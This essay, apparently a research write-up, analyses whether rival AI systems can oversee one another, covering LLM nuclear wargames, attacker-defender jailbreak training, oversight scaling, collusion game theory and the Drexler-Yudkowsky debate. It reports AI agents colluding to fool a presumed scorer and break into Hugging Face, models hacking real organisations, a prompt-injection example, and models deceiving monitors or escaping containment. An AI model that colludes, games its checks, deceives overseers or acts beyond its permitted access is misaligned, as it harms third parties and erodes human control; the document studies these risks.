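The forecasts were fairly good when the game had no deadline but could fail badly when it had one. On turn 11 of a crisis limited to 12 turns, Claude had a territorial lead of 3.98, and a lead of 5 would have won the game. Claude took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakness, but GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. In another game, GPT-5.2 spent 18 turns building a reputation for restraint. Gemini relied on that reputation and forecast that GPT-5.2 would launch a conventional attack on the last turn, but GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear one.

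Forecasts like these would be a poor basis for yielding, because each side's confidence was highest just before it turned out to be wrong. But Payne's evidence on deadlines is limited. GPT-5.2 won six of its 12 games against other models, and all six wins were in games with a deadline. If deadlines made no difference, this would happen about 3% of the time. The crises with deadlines also had different stories from those without, so the deadline may not be the only cause.

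The models' announcements were least reliable when they mattered most, as Fearon's argument would suggest. At low levels of conflict, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time. It went further than it had announced 70% of the time at the middle level and 60% at the high level. Its opponents could see this in the record but didn't adjust. Nuclear threats also rarely made anyone back down. Opponents reduced their level of force after only 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions.

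Eight of the available actions were concessions, and no model ever chose one, even when it was losing. The mildest action any of them chose was to return to the starting line, in 6.9% of cases. If AGIs behaved like this, the weaker one would not defer to the stronger one before a conflict.

The rules of the game may explain much of this. On each turn, the side that chooses the more escalatory action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and enough territory wins the game. Both sides lose forces when they fight, but the game counts as mutual destruction only if both choose all-out nuclear war on the same turn. A player who wants to win therefore has little reason to concede. Payne suggests that training may have made concessions hard for the models, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. He could separate these explanations from the effect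 of the rules by running the same crises under rules that reward compromise.

### What these games can validate

A wargame can show that a model is capable of something, but it is much harder to show that a model is safe. Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war once, which shows that it is capable of doing so. Claude never chose it in 14 appearances, counting both sides of the game it played against itself. But a model that chose all-out war 19% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of never choosing it in 14 appearances. A model might also behave differently because it realises that the war isn't real.

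Games can also test how well one model predicts another under the same rules. They can't show who would win a real war, because the designers decide how much each move achieves. Claude lost when its lead of 3.98 became a deficit of 5 within two turns. Payne's rules allowed a nuclear threat to reverse the war that quickly, but the game can't show whether one would do so in a real war.

In a small simulation from 2026, Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek each played the company that made them, competing for computing power, money and influence over three simulated years. Juries of Claude, GPT and Gemini approved the players' moves and scored the results. When the designers gave alignment more weight in the scoring, the players showed more restraint, and when they gave it less, the players gathered more resources. Communication led to more cooperation, but the players couldn't lie about their actions,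 so this may not hold where rivals can bluff. DeepSeek was also the only player without its own model on the jury, which could distort the scores because AI judges tend to favour answers from models that resemble them.

The designers call the work a proof of concept and say that three turns are too few to reveal any long-term balance. When a reader asked whether it was hard to make the judges reliable, they replied that the first judges struggled with arithmetic and that newer models fixed this. The fix makes the scoring more consistent, but it doesn't show that real companies would act as they do in the simulation.

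People have to check a simulation against something outside it, as weather forecasters can do every morning. Payne wants to calibrate his games against known patterns of human reasoning, but he points out that no crisis between great powers has ever led to the use of nuclear weapons. Simulated cyberattacks are easier to check because the simulator can run the same software as the real network. A defender can repeat the attack on an exact copy of the network and see whether it works.

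### When a test reaches real systems

This realism is risky because an AI that practises on real software with real hacking tools learns skills that also work outside the simulator, and one wrong setting may let it use them there. According to the Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that some of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, the earliest in April. Also in July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face.

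These incidents make it harder to assume that Drexler's simulators would stay sealed. The attackers in his wargames would be far more capable than today's models, and their task would be to find weaknesses that nobody else had noticed, which might include weaknesses in the simulator itself. People would also want to run many games. If each game had a one in 1,000 chance of reaching a real system, the chance of at least one escape in 1,000 games would be about 63%. Cutting the simulator off from every outside network would lower the risk, but it would also make the simulation less realistic.

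An escape could start the war that the simulation was meant to prevent. Payne's game includes a similar danger. A random accident occasionally makes a player's move more aggressive than intended, and only that player knows it was an accident. Some models treated their own accidents as a chance to look dangerously unpredictable. A company whose test had escaped could tell its rivals what had happened, but they would have to decide whether to believe it while their own systems were under attack.

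## Upgrading the rivals without losing the balance between them

The models in Payne's crises stayed the same from one game to the next. In a working multi-party system, developers would keep improving the parties, and any improvement could change which of them can check the others.

Suppose an AI assistant reads a company's email. An attacking system sends it a message containing a prompt injection, a hidden instruction to forward the customer list, and the assistant obeys. Developers then reward the assistant for ignoring such messages and finishing its real task. Once the trick stops working, the attacker has to find another to earn a reward, and the process repeats.

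This loop can improve both systems because each gives the other something new to learn from. A defender learns nothing more from a fixed collection of attacks once it can resist them all, and an attacker that always succeeds gains nothing by trying a harder method.

### When every upgrade wins and nobody improves

A series of successful upgrades can also return both programs to where they started. Suppose program A always plays rock and program B always plays scissors. Their developers take turns upgrading them, each time to beat the other's latest version.

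| Upgrade | A plays | B plays | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | Rock | Scissors | A |
| B | Rock | Paper | B |
| A | Scissors | Paper | A |
| B | Scissors | Rock | B |
| A | Paper | Rock | A |
| B | Paper | Scissors | B |
| A | Rock | Scissors | A |

All six upgrades succeed, but the programs end up where they started. Developers who tested each version only against its latest opponent would count six improvements.

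*Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) calls this kind of training an arms race and describes an alternative in which each new controller trains against a pool of all the earlier adversaries. In rock-paper-scissors, if each upgrade is the best reply to everything the opponent has played so far, the shares of rock, paper and scissors in each pool approach one third. On average, no opponent can beat a program that plays this mixture.

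*DACE* (2026) defines two faults that can stop language models from improving in such a loop. An attacker's strategy collapses when it relies on a few kinds of attack. *DACE* measures this by dividing the entropy of the attacker's choices by the highest entropy possible. An attacker that divides its attempts equally among four kinds scores 1, while one that uses a single kind 97% of the time and the others 1% each scores 0.12. A defender forgets when old attacks start working again. If a set of attacks succeeded 5% of the time at an earlier stage and succeeds 20% of the time now, the forgetting is 15 percentage points. To prevent both faults, *DACE* rewards the attacker for variety and keeps replaying old attacks to the defender.

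### Training attackers and defenders together

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had one language model play both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrote requests to make them more likely to get a harmful answer, the defender replied, and a separate classifier scored the result.

In an idealised version of the game, no request at equilibrium produces an answer that the classifier counts as harmful. Suppose a refusal always scores zero and a harmful answer scores less. If the defender gave a harmful answer to some request, the attacker would gain by making that request, and the defender would then gain by refusing it, so the two would not be at equilibrium. The defender could still give harmful answers that the classifier overlooks, and Liu and colleagues concede that training is unlikely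 to reach the exact equilibrium.

A defender could also avoid harmful answers by refusing everything. To prevent this, half of the starting requests were harmless, and the defender lost points for refusing those. Other researchers use two separate models and train them in turn. *MAGIC* (2026) freezes the attacker while the defender learns, and *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) also freezes the defender while the attacker learns.

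The table shows how often attacks from four public test collections succeeded against Qwen2.5-14B, one of the models that Liu and colleagues trained.

| Test | Before training | After training on fixed attacks | After training against a changing attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| WildGuard | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| DAN | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |

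Training the defender against an attacker that kept learning gave better protection on three of the four tests. The attacks were also more varied: an attacker trained against a fixed defender used the same tactic 86.3% of the time, but when both learned, no tactic was used more than 30% of the time. The protection was weaker against X-Teaming, a method that plans an attack over several messages, where the attack success rate fell only from 76% to 66%.

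A defender can also score perfectly in training and still be easy to attack. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), the defender learned from pairs of good and bad responses. At the end of each of the last five rounds, it favoured the good response more strongly than the original model did in all 20 of the most recent pairs. Yet in the last few rounds of attacker training, 57–65% of attacks succeeded, about the same as against a defender that received no training (51–67%). Each update to the defender took only about 12 training steps, so longer training might have worked better.

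OpenAI has run the loop on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker trained against many defenders, using about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on its main models. Training rewarded the attacker for successful attacks that followed the rules, and the defenders for resisting those attacks and completing their original task.

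In a smaller experiment, the attacker's success rate dipped whenever the defender learned to stop a strategy, then recovered as the attacker moved on to another. Later versions of the attacker did better than earlier ones against nearly every version of the defender, unlike in rock-paper-scissors, where a new version loses to some old ones. The defender's results on separate tests also improved fairly steadily, so both sides seem to have made real progress. In preliminary experiments with only one defender, attackers often settled on a narrow range of methods. Adding defenders with different weaknesses made the attacks more varied.

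OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-Red then succeeded against GPT-5.6 less than 4% of the time in a set of scenarios outside that training. But GPT-Red had only trained against models up to GPT-5.5, so its success rate could rise again once it trains against GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues plan to keep upgrading both sides and say that robustness is far from solved.

### How far behind an overseer can fall

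The loop stops working if one party becomes too weak to find the other's faults. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how quickly this happens as the gap in ability grows. Language models of different strengths played four games, each between an overseer and an opponent that tries to defeat oversight. The last column gives the overseer's estimated chance of success against an opponent 400 points ahead in general ability.

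| Game | Overseer | Opponent | Overseer succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers, who discuss and vote on whom to expel | A killer hiding among them | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge, who decides which debater is right | Two debaters arguing opposite sides | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer, who looks for a hidden fault in a program | A programmer who adds a fault that one particular input triggers | 10.0% |
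| Wargames | A monitor, which tries to contain a fictional company's AI | The AI, which tries to gain trust and escape | 9.4% |

In each simulated month of the wargame, the monitor and the AI each send five actions to a narrator, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which writes an account of what happened. After five months, the narrator decides whether the AI has escaped.

The points come from the Elo system, which chess players use. If the overseer's score is E_G and the opponent's is E_H, the overseer wins with probability

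1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

In each game, Engels and colleagues gave every model one score as an overseer and another as an opponent. A player 100 points behind wins 36% of the time, one 200 points behind wins 24%, and one 400 points behind wins 9%. The researchers measured general ability using scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, and fitted lines to show how it affected the scores in each game.

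In Debate, more capable models were better judges, but more capable debaters were no better at defeating the judge. In the wargame, more capable monitors also did better, while more capable escaping AIs did about the same. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the programmer more than the reviewer, mostly because stronger models wrote more faults that worked. Their working faults were no harder to detect than those from weaker models.

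The success rates in the table are for an overseer that can use intermediaries. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one, and so on, and every check has to succeed. Suppose a game favours the overseer enough to give it an even chance against a system 400 points ahead, and each point of general ability adds one point in the game. With one intermediary halfway between them, each of the two checks has a 76% chance of success, and the chance that both succeed is 58%. With three evenly spaced intermediaries, the overall chance falls to 52%. If the game favours neither side, using one intermediary lowers the chance from 9% to 6%.

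These estimates are rough. The models in the study differed by at most 274 points, so Engels and colleagues had to extrapolate to reach 400, and nobody played a chain of games. The models date from early 2025 or before, and they were deceptive because they were instructed to be. The 51.7% for Debate is only slightly better than the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. Still, none of the four estimates would justify trusting a lone overseer 400 points behind.

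### Whether rivals stay close

The leading AI companies have often overtaken one another, and their models have sometimes been close. In early 2025, the highest-rated OpenAI model that Engels and colleagues used was only 21 points ahead of the highest-rated Google model on Chatbot Arena. By the Elo formula, people would prefer the Google model's answer about 47% of the time. But a company could have a much stronger model that nobody outside the company has tested.

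The pattern might not continue once AI speeds up AI research, because the company with the best model could improve its models fastest. Suppose each doubling of ability takes half as long as the one before (eight months, then four, then two), and a second company follows the same path one month later.

| Months since the leader started | Leader's ability | Follower's ability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
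| 8 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 12 | 4 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| 14 | 8 | 5.7 | 1.4 |
| 15 | 16 | 8 | 2.0 |
| 15.5 | 32 | 11.3 | 2.8 |
| 15.75 | 64 | 13.5 | 4.8 |

The follower stays one month behind, but a month's lead represents more and more progress. Real progress couldn't keep accelerating like this, since experiments take time and companies need chips. The follower might also catch up by copying the leader's methods or hiring its staff. The lead changed often while people did most of the research, but that is weak evidence about what happens when AI does it.

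A developer that owned all the rival AIs could pause the strongest until the others caught up, but competing companies would have to persuade the leader to slow down. Brin proposes splitting successful AIs into smaller successors, which limits their power only if the successors really compete. A commenter on *Half-baked alignment idea*, the LessWrong version of ozb's proposal for a mixed population, similarly warned that an AI could build a swarm of small, obedient AIs and use their votes to remove anyone it disliked. A supporter replied that each AI should have only as much authority as humans give it, but humans would then need to be able to tell real rivals from AIs that another AI controls.

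The same discussion included an argument against ozb's wide range of abilities. If a few AIs are much smarter than the rest, they could seize power before the others notice, whereas AIs of roughly equal strength could join forces against any that misbehaved.

### Attacking before a rival's upgrade

Fearon's condition for a settlement, as applied to a single dispute, doesn't account for future changes in strength. A party that expects to be weaker after its rival's next upgrade may prefer to fight now, even if both agree on the odds of winning.

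Suppose A and B dispute control of a data centre worth 1 in each of two periods. A war now would settle who controls it in both periods and reduce each side's payoff by 0.1 per period. A has a 90% chance of winning now, but only a 10% chance after B's upgrade.

- If A attacks now, it can expect 2 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 1.6.
- If A keeps the peace, it can get at most 1 in the first period. In the second, B could expect 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from a war, so B will leave A no more than 0.2. A's total is at most 1.2.

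So A attacks. B would promise A a larger share of the second period to prevent this, but nothing would make B keep the promise once it was stronger. Game theorists call this a commitment problem.

A smaller shift doesn't have to lead to war. If A's chance falls from 60% to 30%, attacking is worth 2 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 1. B can offer A up to 1 in the first period and will concede up to 0.4 in the second, so peace can satisfy A. In general, if A's chance of winning is p₁ now and p₂ later, and fighting costs each side c per period, peace can't satisfy A when

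2(p₁ − c) > 1 + p₂ + c.

With only two periods, a party with an even chance of winning never gains by attacking, but with more periods it can. Suppose there are five periods, and A's chance of winning falls from 50% to 10% after the first. Attacking is worth 5 × 0.4 = 2 to A, while peace is worth at most 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8. If a war between superintelligences would decide who is in control for centuries, even equal rivals could have a strong reason to strike first.

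The power to shut down a rival makes this worse because it reduces the losses from an attack. One participant in the *Half-baked alignment idea* discussion wanted AIs to have a fast way to stop each other without fighting. Suppose A's chance of winning will fall from 70% to 30%. If an attack makes each side lose 0.1 per period, attacking is worth 1.2 to A, and peace can give A up to 1.4. If A can use a shutdown command that makes each side lose only 0.01 per period, attacking is worth 1.38 and peace at most 1.31, so A does better by attacking.

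A party might also attack because it misjudges its rival's progress. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) discusses this risk under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposal for the United States and China to deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening sabotage. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and conclude that it was about to build a superintelligence. They might also miss a better algorithm that needed few chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised many of them in January 2025 with a model developed relatively cheaply.

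AI Frontiers describes how such doubts could build up. If one side thinks the other suspects it is close to superintelligence, it expects an attack and considers attacking first. The other side can follow the same reasoning. The article offers no formal model or data, but AI rivals would face the same uncertainty if they couldn't tell when the next upgrade was coming or how large it would be.

Developers who control the whole system could upgrade every party at once, in small steps, so that no party expects to fall far behind. They could also let the parties report each other but allow only humans to shut one down. A party that wanted to strike first would then have to convince humans of a false accusation. This rule protects the parties from each other only if humans can judge accusations quickly enough and no party can disable a rival by other means.

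### Whether rivalry teaches deception

A system that practises against deceptive rivals may get better at deceiving. In an online exchange with Drexler, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of superintelligence for more than two decades, argued that a group of AIs built to detect each other's deceptions would constantly be thinking about minds, conflict and deception. He considers it safer, though still probably fatal, to build one AI that thinks only about a narrow engineering problem. Its developers could add an alarm that goes off if it starts to reason about minds, which would be useless in a system whose job is to do exactly that.

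Another participant doubted that anyone could develop a powerful enough technology without thinking about minds. Yudkowsky's precaution also comes too late for today's language models, which learn about deception from human writing. Payne's models misled their opponents although he hadn't trained them to.

Training can still make a model much better at deceiving others. GPT-Red posed as a trusted administrator and got an AI that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. OpenAI limits this danger by keeping the attacker separate from the models it releases, which it rewards for resisting deception. Liu and colleagues instead trained one model to both attack and defend. Their safety tests measure how the model responds to other people's requests, so they can't show whether it has become more willing to deceive its users.

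In *Half-baked alignment idea*, ozb wanted agents to survive by winning other agents' cooperation. Commenters made a related objection, that this rewards agents for seeming cooperative, so they would keep getting better at deceiving one another and at detecting deception. ozb accepted that this would happen, as it does among humans, but argued that evolution gave humans some real altruism because it is hard to fake, and that a training environment with plentiful resources and large rewards for cooperation could do better.

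The commenter wasn't convinced, because agents will generally abuse a test of cooperation if they can, and developers want AIs that have no wish to deceive, rather than AIs that try to and get caught. Agents might also behave worse after training if resources became scarce. ozb's answer depends on deception being harder than honesty, which may not hold for a superintelligence. The results from Engels and colleagues don't settle the question, because general ability helped the villagers more than the killer in Mafia, but helped the side with something to hide in Backdoor Code.

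### Values that change with each upgrade

An upgrade can also change a system's values. In the online discussion with Seth Herd about 100 AGIs, a critic argued that an AI can't fully predict a successor more capable than itself, because if it could, it wouldn't need to build the successor. Each upgrade could therefore change the system's values slightly, and the changes would add up. If every upgrade had a 1% chance of destroying some essential value, the chance of losing that value within 100 upgrades would be 63%.

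Herd replied that an AI would try to pass its goals on to its successors, which would work against the drift. He also thought some drift would be harmless if the AI kept its main goal of following a particular person's instructions, because that person could tell it to shut down for correction. The critic answered that the problem changes and gets harder as each successor becomes more capable. Neither had measurements to show which effect would be stronger.

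Competition adds another source of drift, because upgrades reinforce whatever wins. If an auditor wins more disputes by exaggerating, training will strengthen that habit. Rivals with different values might notice and report it. But if the judge rewards exaggeration in all of them, they may all change in the same way, and comparing them would not reveal the change. Developers could keep earlier versions for comparison, just as they can keep a pool of old attackers. An old copy would show that an auditor now describes the same fault in more alarming terms, but it might be too weak to tell whether the auditor is exaggerating or has understood the fault better.

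## Collusion between the rivals

Two AI systems that win points only from each other can't both gain points by keeping quiet about each other's faults, but they can both benefit in other ways. Suppose two such systems audit each other's work for a bank, and the bank gives them more freedom after clean audits. If each values that freedom at 4, keeping quiet is worth 8 to the pair, and the bank bears the loss.

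In a zero-sum game with three players, two can both gain at the third's expense. Suppose people control eight data centres and each of two AIs controls one. If the AIs seize people's eight and divide them equally, each AI ends up with five. The two AIs therefore have a common interest in taking data centres from people.

The theorems about debate rule out such common interests by assuming that the debaters want only to win, which designers can't guarantee.

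### When keeping quiet pays

Parties that meet repeatedly can hold each other to a bargain. Suppose two parties agree to hide each other's misconduct. Each gets c for every round in which both keep quiet. A party that exposes the other gets b once, but the bargain then ends and that party gets only d in each later round. Assume b > c > d.

Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a party puts on the next round compared with the present one. It is lower if the party is impatient or expects its developers to replace it soon. Keeping quiet forever is worth

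c + δc + δ²c + … = c/(1 − δ).

Exposing the other party now is worth

b + δd + δ²d + … = b + δd/(1 − δ).

Keeping quiet is at least as good when c ≥ (1 − δ)b + δd, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (b − c)/(b − d).

If c is 4, d is 0 and the reward b is 10, collusion holds when δ is at least 0.6. Raising b to 40 raises the threshold to 0.9. If δ reflects only the risk of replacement, a reward of 40 breaks up collusion between parties that each have more than a 10% chance of being replaced each round. If that chance is 1%, the reward has to exceed 400.

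A bargain to collude can last when the threshold is met, but the parties may never reach one. If each party expects the other to expose it every time, neither gains by keeping quiet alone, so mutual exposure is also an equilibrium.

Frequently replacing a party also lowers δ, but only if the party cares about its own future. An AI that wants the world to contain more paperclips may not mind being replaced if its successor or its rival will make them.

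### What a very large prize does

Suppose each round of collusion also has a one in 1,000 chance of giving the parties permanent control of whatever people were using to reward them. If each party values this control at V, a round of collusion is worth 4 + V/1,000 on average to each party.

| Value of the prize to each party | Average value of a round of collusion | Threshold if exposing pays 10 | Threshold if exposing pays 40 |
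|---|---|---|---|
| No prize | 4 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 10,000 | 14 | 0 | 0.65 |
| 100,000 | 104 | 0 | 0 |

When the threshold is zero, collusion benefits even a party that gives no weight to later rounds. With a prize of 100,000, an informer's reward of 40 makes no difference, and people would have to offer more than 104 for it to have an effect.

In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make this point with the example of a city of sociopaths governed by children. The children reward informers from a treasure chest, which works until the sociopaths can take the chest. Yudkowsky and Soares expect misaligned AIs to be most tempted to seize power when AIs are about to help people build an aligned superintelligence, because the misaligned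 AIs would then lose their last chance to do so.

The more parties share the gains from collusion, the smaller the reward needed to tempt one of them to inform. If 20 equal parties could certainly seize everything, each would get 5%, so in principle a reward of 6% would be enough. But the informer would have to believe that people would deliver the reward and that the other 19 wouldn't take it away. A low chance of success for the conspirators makes collusion less attractive and the promised reward more believable.

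### The case that capable AIs will coordinate

In a 2022 list of reasons he expects advanced AI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky argued that 20 superintelligences with different goals have an obvious equilibrium in which they cooperate with one another but not with humanity. In his view, people can't take part in this cooperation because they can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code.

Yudkowsky also gave an example with only two AIs. One secretly wants to fill the universe with staples and designs a molecular machine for its human operators. The other secretly wants paperclips and has to check the design. The designer could commit itself to giving half the universe to any checker that approves the design. If the checker can verify this commitment by reasoning about the designer's code, it has a reason to approve a dangerous machine, even though the two have never exchanged a message.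 He says human-level intelligences couldn't do this.

Such a bargain doesn't depend on repeated rounds. The programs that cooperate by proving facts about each other's code reach a similar bargain in theory, but they are short and easy to read. Current language models predict one another poorly, and nobody can prove much about what a large neural network will do. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore mainly about far more capable systems.

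A participant in another online discussion argued that rivals can collude without reading each other's code. Powerful parties can conspire against weaker ones, the participant said, simply because they communicate with each other faster and more precisely, as rival colonial powers could against the people whose land they wanted. A critic replied that colonial powers mostly fought each other, and that some peoples fared much better than others depending on which power they sided with. The first participant asked how often playing the powers off against each other had left a colonised people better off. The comparison supports both the claim that rivals keep fighting and the worry that their fighting may not protect anyone else.

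### Twelve conditions

Drexler argues that collusion between AIs is possible but not inevitable. In a section of his 2019 report, which he reprinted in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he lists six conditions that make collusion easier and six that make it harder. The last column of this table connects these conditions to the calculations above.

| Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder | Why it matters |
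|---|---|---|
| Few parties | Many parties | More parties means more possible informers |
| Collusion works even if some refuse | Collusion fails unless everyone joins | One informer may be enough |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories and opposed goals | Parties are less likely to make the same choice |
| Free communication | Few, restricted channels | Parties have trouble agreeing on terms |
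| Repeated decisions and visible actions | Single decisions and limited visibility | Parties can't punish an informer later |
| Everyone knows these conditions hold | Parties lack this shared knowledge | Nobody can be sure the others would go along |

Drexler argues that developers have ordinary reasons to choose the conditions in the second column. Several different systems produce better proposals than one, and different critics find more faults. A fixed model that keeps no memory of earlier problems gives more consistent results and cannot build up a relationship with its rivals.

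A participant in the discussion about colonial powers described how this might work. An AI service answers a request about a hospital patient, then loses all record of it. Milliseconds later it is checking the structure of a building. It doesn't know who sent either request or whether anyone is watching. But much of the work that companies want from AI agents takes hours or days, and an agent that forgot everything between steps couldn't do it.

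Adding more parties can also make collusion easier. One of Drexler's readers pointed out that dictators keep their inner circles small because a larger circle makes it easier for a rebel to gather enough supporters. Drexler answered that defectors make large conspiracies harder, even among people. Both can be right, depending on how many conspirators a plot needs. Suppose each party has a 30% chance of being willing to join, independently of the others, and five are enough to seize power. The chance of finding at least five is about 1% among six parties and 76% among 20. But if the plot needs every party, adding parties makes it less likely to succeed.

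### The exchange between Drexler and Yudkowsky

Drexler posted the lists again in 2022, complaining that many researchers still dismissed systems of several AIs because they assumed the AIs would collude. Yudkowsky replied that if 20 entities much smarter than people can all do better by cooperating, it is hubris to think people can prevent it. He argued that each entity could imagine the range of systems it might be dealing with, estimate how likely they are to cooperate, and cooperate too if that likelihood is high enough.

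A party gains from joining a plot only if the others are likely enough to keep quiet, and how likely depends on the stakes. Suppose successful collusion is worth 100 to each party, informing is worth 10, and a party loses 50 if it joins a plot that someone exposes. With two parties, joining is better than informing if the other has more than a 40% chance of keeping quiet. With 20 parties, the other 19 must all keep quiet. If they decide independently, each must have about a 95% chance of doing so. This supports Drexler's preference for many parties, but only if their decisions are independent.

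Drexler didn't consider Yudkowsky's reply an argument against his proposal. He quoted the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had written that the case for inevitable collusion makes many assumptions that nobody had stated. Drexler thought dismissing a promising approach required something like a theorem. Yudkowsky answered that he didn't expect a formal proof, because some possible set of 20 superintelligences would contain a defector. He wanted to know which systems people could actually create with present training methods.

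He also conceded that developers could probably keep relatively weak artificial general intelligences from cooperating, but asked what those systems could do to stop someone else from destroying the world with stronger ones six months later. Drexler answered that systems limited to narrow tasks could still be excellent at engineering, planning and testing defences. People could use them to build defences before a hostile AI appeared, and could restrict the resources available to it. By this point they disagreed less about whether collusion is inevitable than about whether systems weak enough to be kept from colluding could do enough to help.

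Some of the claims in this dispute concern what is possible, while others predict what will happen:

| Claim | Who makes it | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Some arrangements of untrustworthy superintelligent systems would resist collusion | Drexler | Existence |
| Developers can readily build such an arrangement | Drexler | Forecast |
| Twenty superintelligences have an equilibrium in which they cooperate against humanity | Yudkowsky | Existence |
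| AIs smart enough to matter will probably collude | Yudkowsky and Soares | Forecast |

The two existence claims are compatible, as mutual silence and mutual exposure can both be equilibria of one game. Drexler says he is giving an example to refute a universal claim, so he doesn't accept the objection that some similar design would fail. But as a commenter told him, developers need to know how likely each design is to work to choose which ones to pursue. Drexler agreed that such considerations matter. Neither he nor Yudkowsky offered measurements that would support a forecast.

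### Copies

The commenter was particularly worried about copies of a single model. A copy that reasons about what systems like itself will do may conclude that they will all make the same choice. In the example with 20 parties, the chance that all 19 others keep quiet then equals the chance that any one of them does, so a 40% chance is enough and the extra parties provide no protection. The commenter knew of no way to train a model to treat its copies as strangers.

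Drexler replied that designers should sometimes count a group of copies as a single source of information. Designers can also restrict what copies tell one another, which prevents plans that depend on new shared knowledge. Denying copies a common clock makes it harder for them to act at the same moment. An auditor could save a copy's state and run it repeatedly under different conditions to see when its account changes. He added that people often take solving alignment to mean being able to trust a single copy, or a system made up only of copies, and that this approach seems riskier than anything he has suggested.

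Developers have a strong incentive to use copies of one model, because their best model is often the best candidate for every role. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, for example, one Gemini model played both debaters. Training rewarded each debater for winning, and with a weak judge the critic invented quotations to defeat its opponent. So copies don't automatically cooperate, at least when they are no more capable than this model and have nothing to gain by cooperating.

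### What pricing programs learned

Competing sellers have long faced a similar choice between collusion and betrayal. Suppose two shops sell identical lamps that cost them $1 each, and eight customers a day will pay up to $2. If both shops charge $2, each makes $4 a day. A shop that charges $1.99 gets all eight customers and makes $7.92, but the other shop then cuts its price and the profits disappear. By the formula above, the high price can last if δ is at least about 0.5. With n shops the threshold is roughly 1 − 1/n, which is 0.8 for five shops and 0.9 for ten.

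Calvano and colleagues tested whether programs would learn to collude without being programmed to. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) summarises their 2020 result. The programs used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program estimates how much each action will earn and adjusts the estimate after every round. They competed in a standard pricing game and consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, without communicating with one another.

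Chica and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2024 with programs that set prices for platforms linking two groups of users, such as drivers and passengers. These programs also learned to collude, especially when each group cared a lot about the size of the other. When the researchers penalised any platform whose price exceeded the market average, collusion fell sharply as the penalty rose and was close to zero when it was large. A regulator would need to choose the average carefully, because if all the platforms charged the same high price, none would exceed the average of their own prices.

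Language models can also collude on prices. Idowu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Keppo and colleagues, who found less collusion when there were more language-model agents and when the agents used different algorithms. Both findings agree with Drexler's lists.

These experiments are the clearest evidence that systems rewarded separately can learn to cooperate at others' expense. They also match the conditions that Drexler warns against, because the programs met the same opponents repeatedly and could respond to each other's prices. Higher prices also increased the sellers' combined reward, whereas two debaters with a zero-sum score cannot increase theirs within the game. A fairer test of the proposal would offer opposed critics a reward outside their scores for keeping quiet, then vary its size.

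### 1,200 agents and a message board

AI agents cooperated on a much larger scale in the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI let researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigate what its agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each agent worked alone and had to retrieve a piece of hidden data by exploiting a particular weakness in a program. This was impossible in perhaps 30–40% of the programs.

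Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. Some noticed traces of other agents in a shared software store, and on 8 July one left a message there asking for help. Within a few hours more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

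The agents had quickly worked out the hidden data for their tasks. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their records and disqualify them for getting it improperly, so they looked for ways to fool the scorer. They hoped to find information about it in Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer, and the agents could have passed by submitting the data they already had.

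The agents organised themselves without human instruction. One agent with a large budget handed out hundreds of assignments. Others developed rules for reserving shared equipment and vetoing risky actions, and some began signing messages to prevent impersonation. The rules sometimes failed. One agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead.

Some agents also took part in experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing. One reasoned, "We should obey collective," tried to delay, and then apparently gave in when another agent insisted. In Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), the Anthropic researcher Andrew Hall calls this "rational sacrifice" one of the most striking findings. The repeated game above doesn't explain it well, because an agent whose run is over can't benefit from later rounds. But many of the volunteers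 had little budget left or believed they had already failed, so they had little to lose by helping the others.

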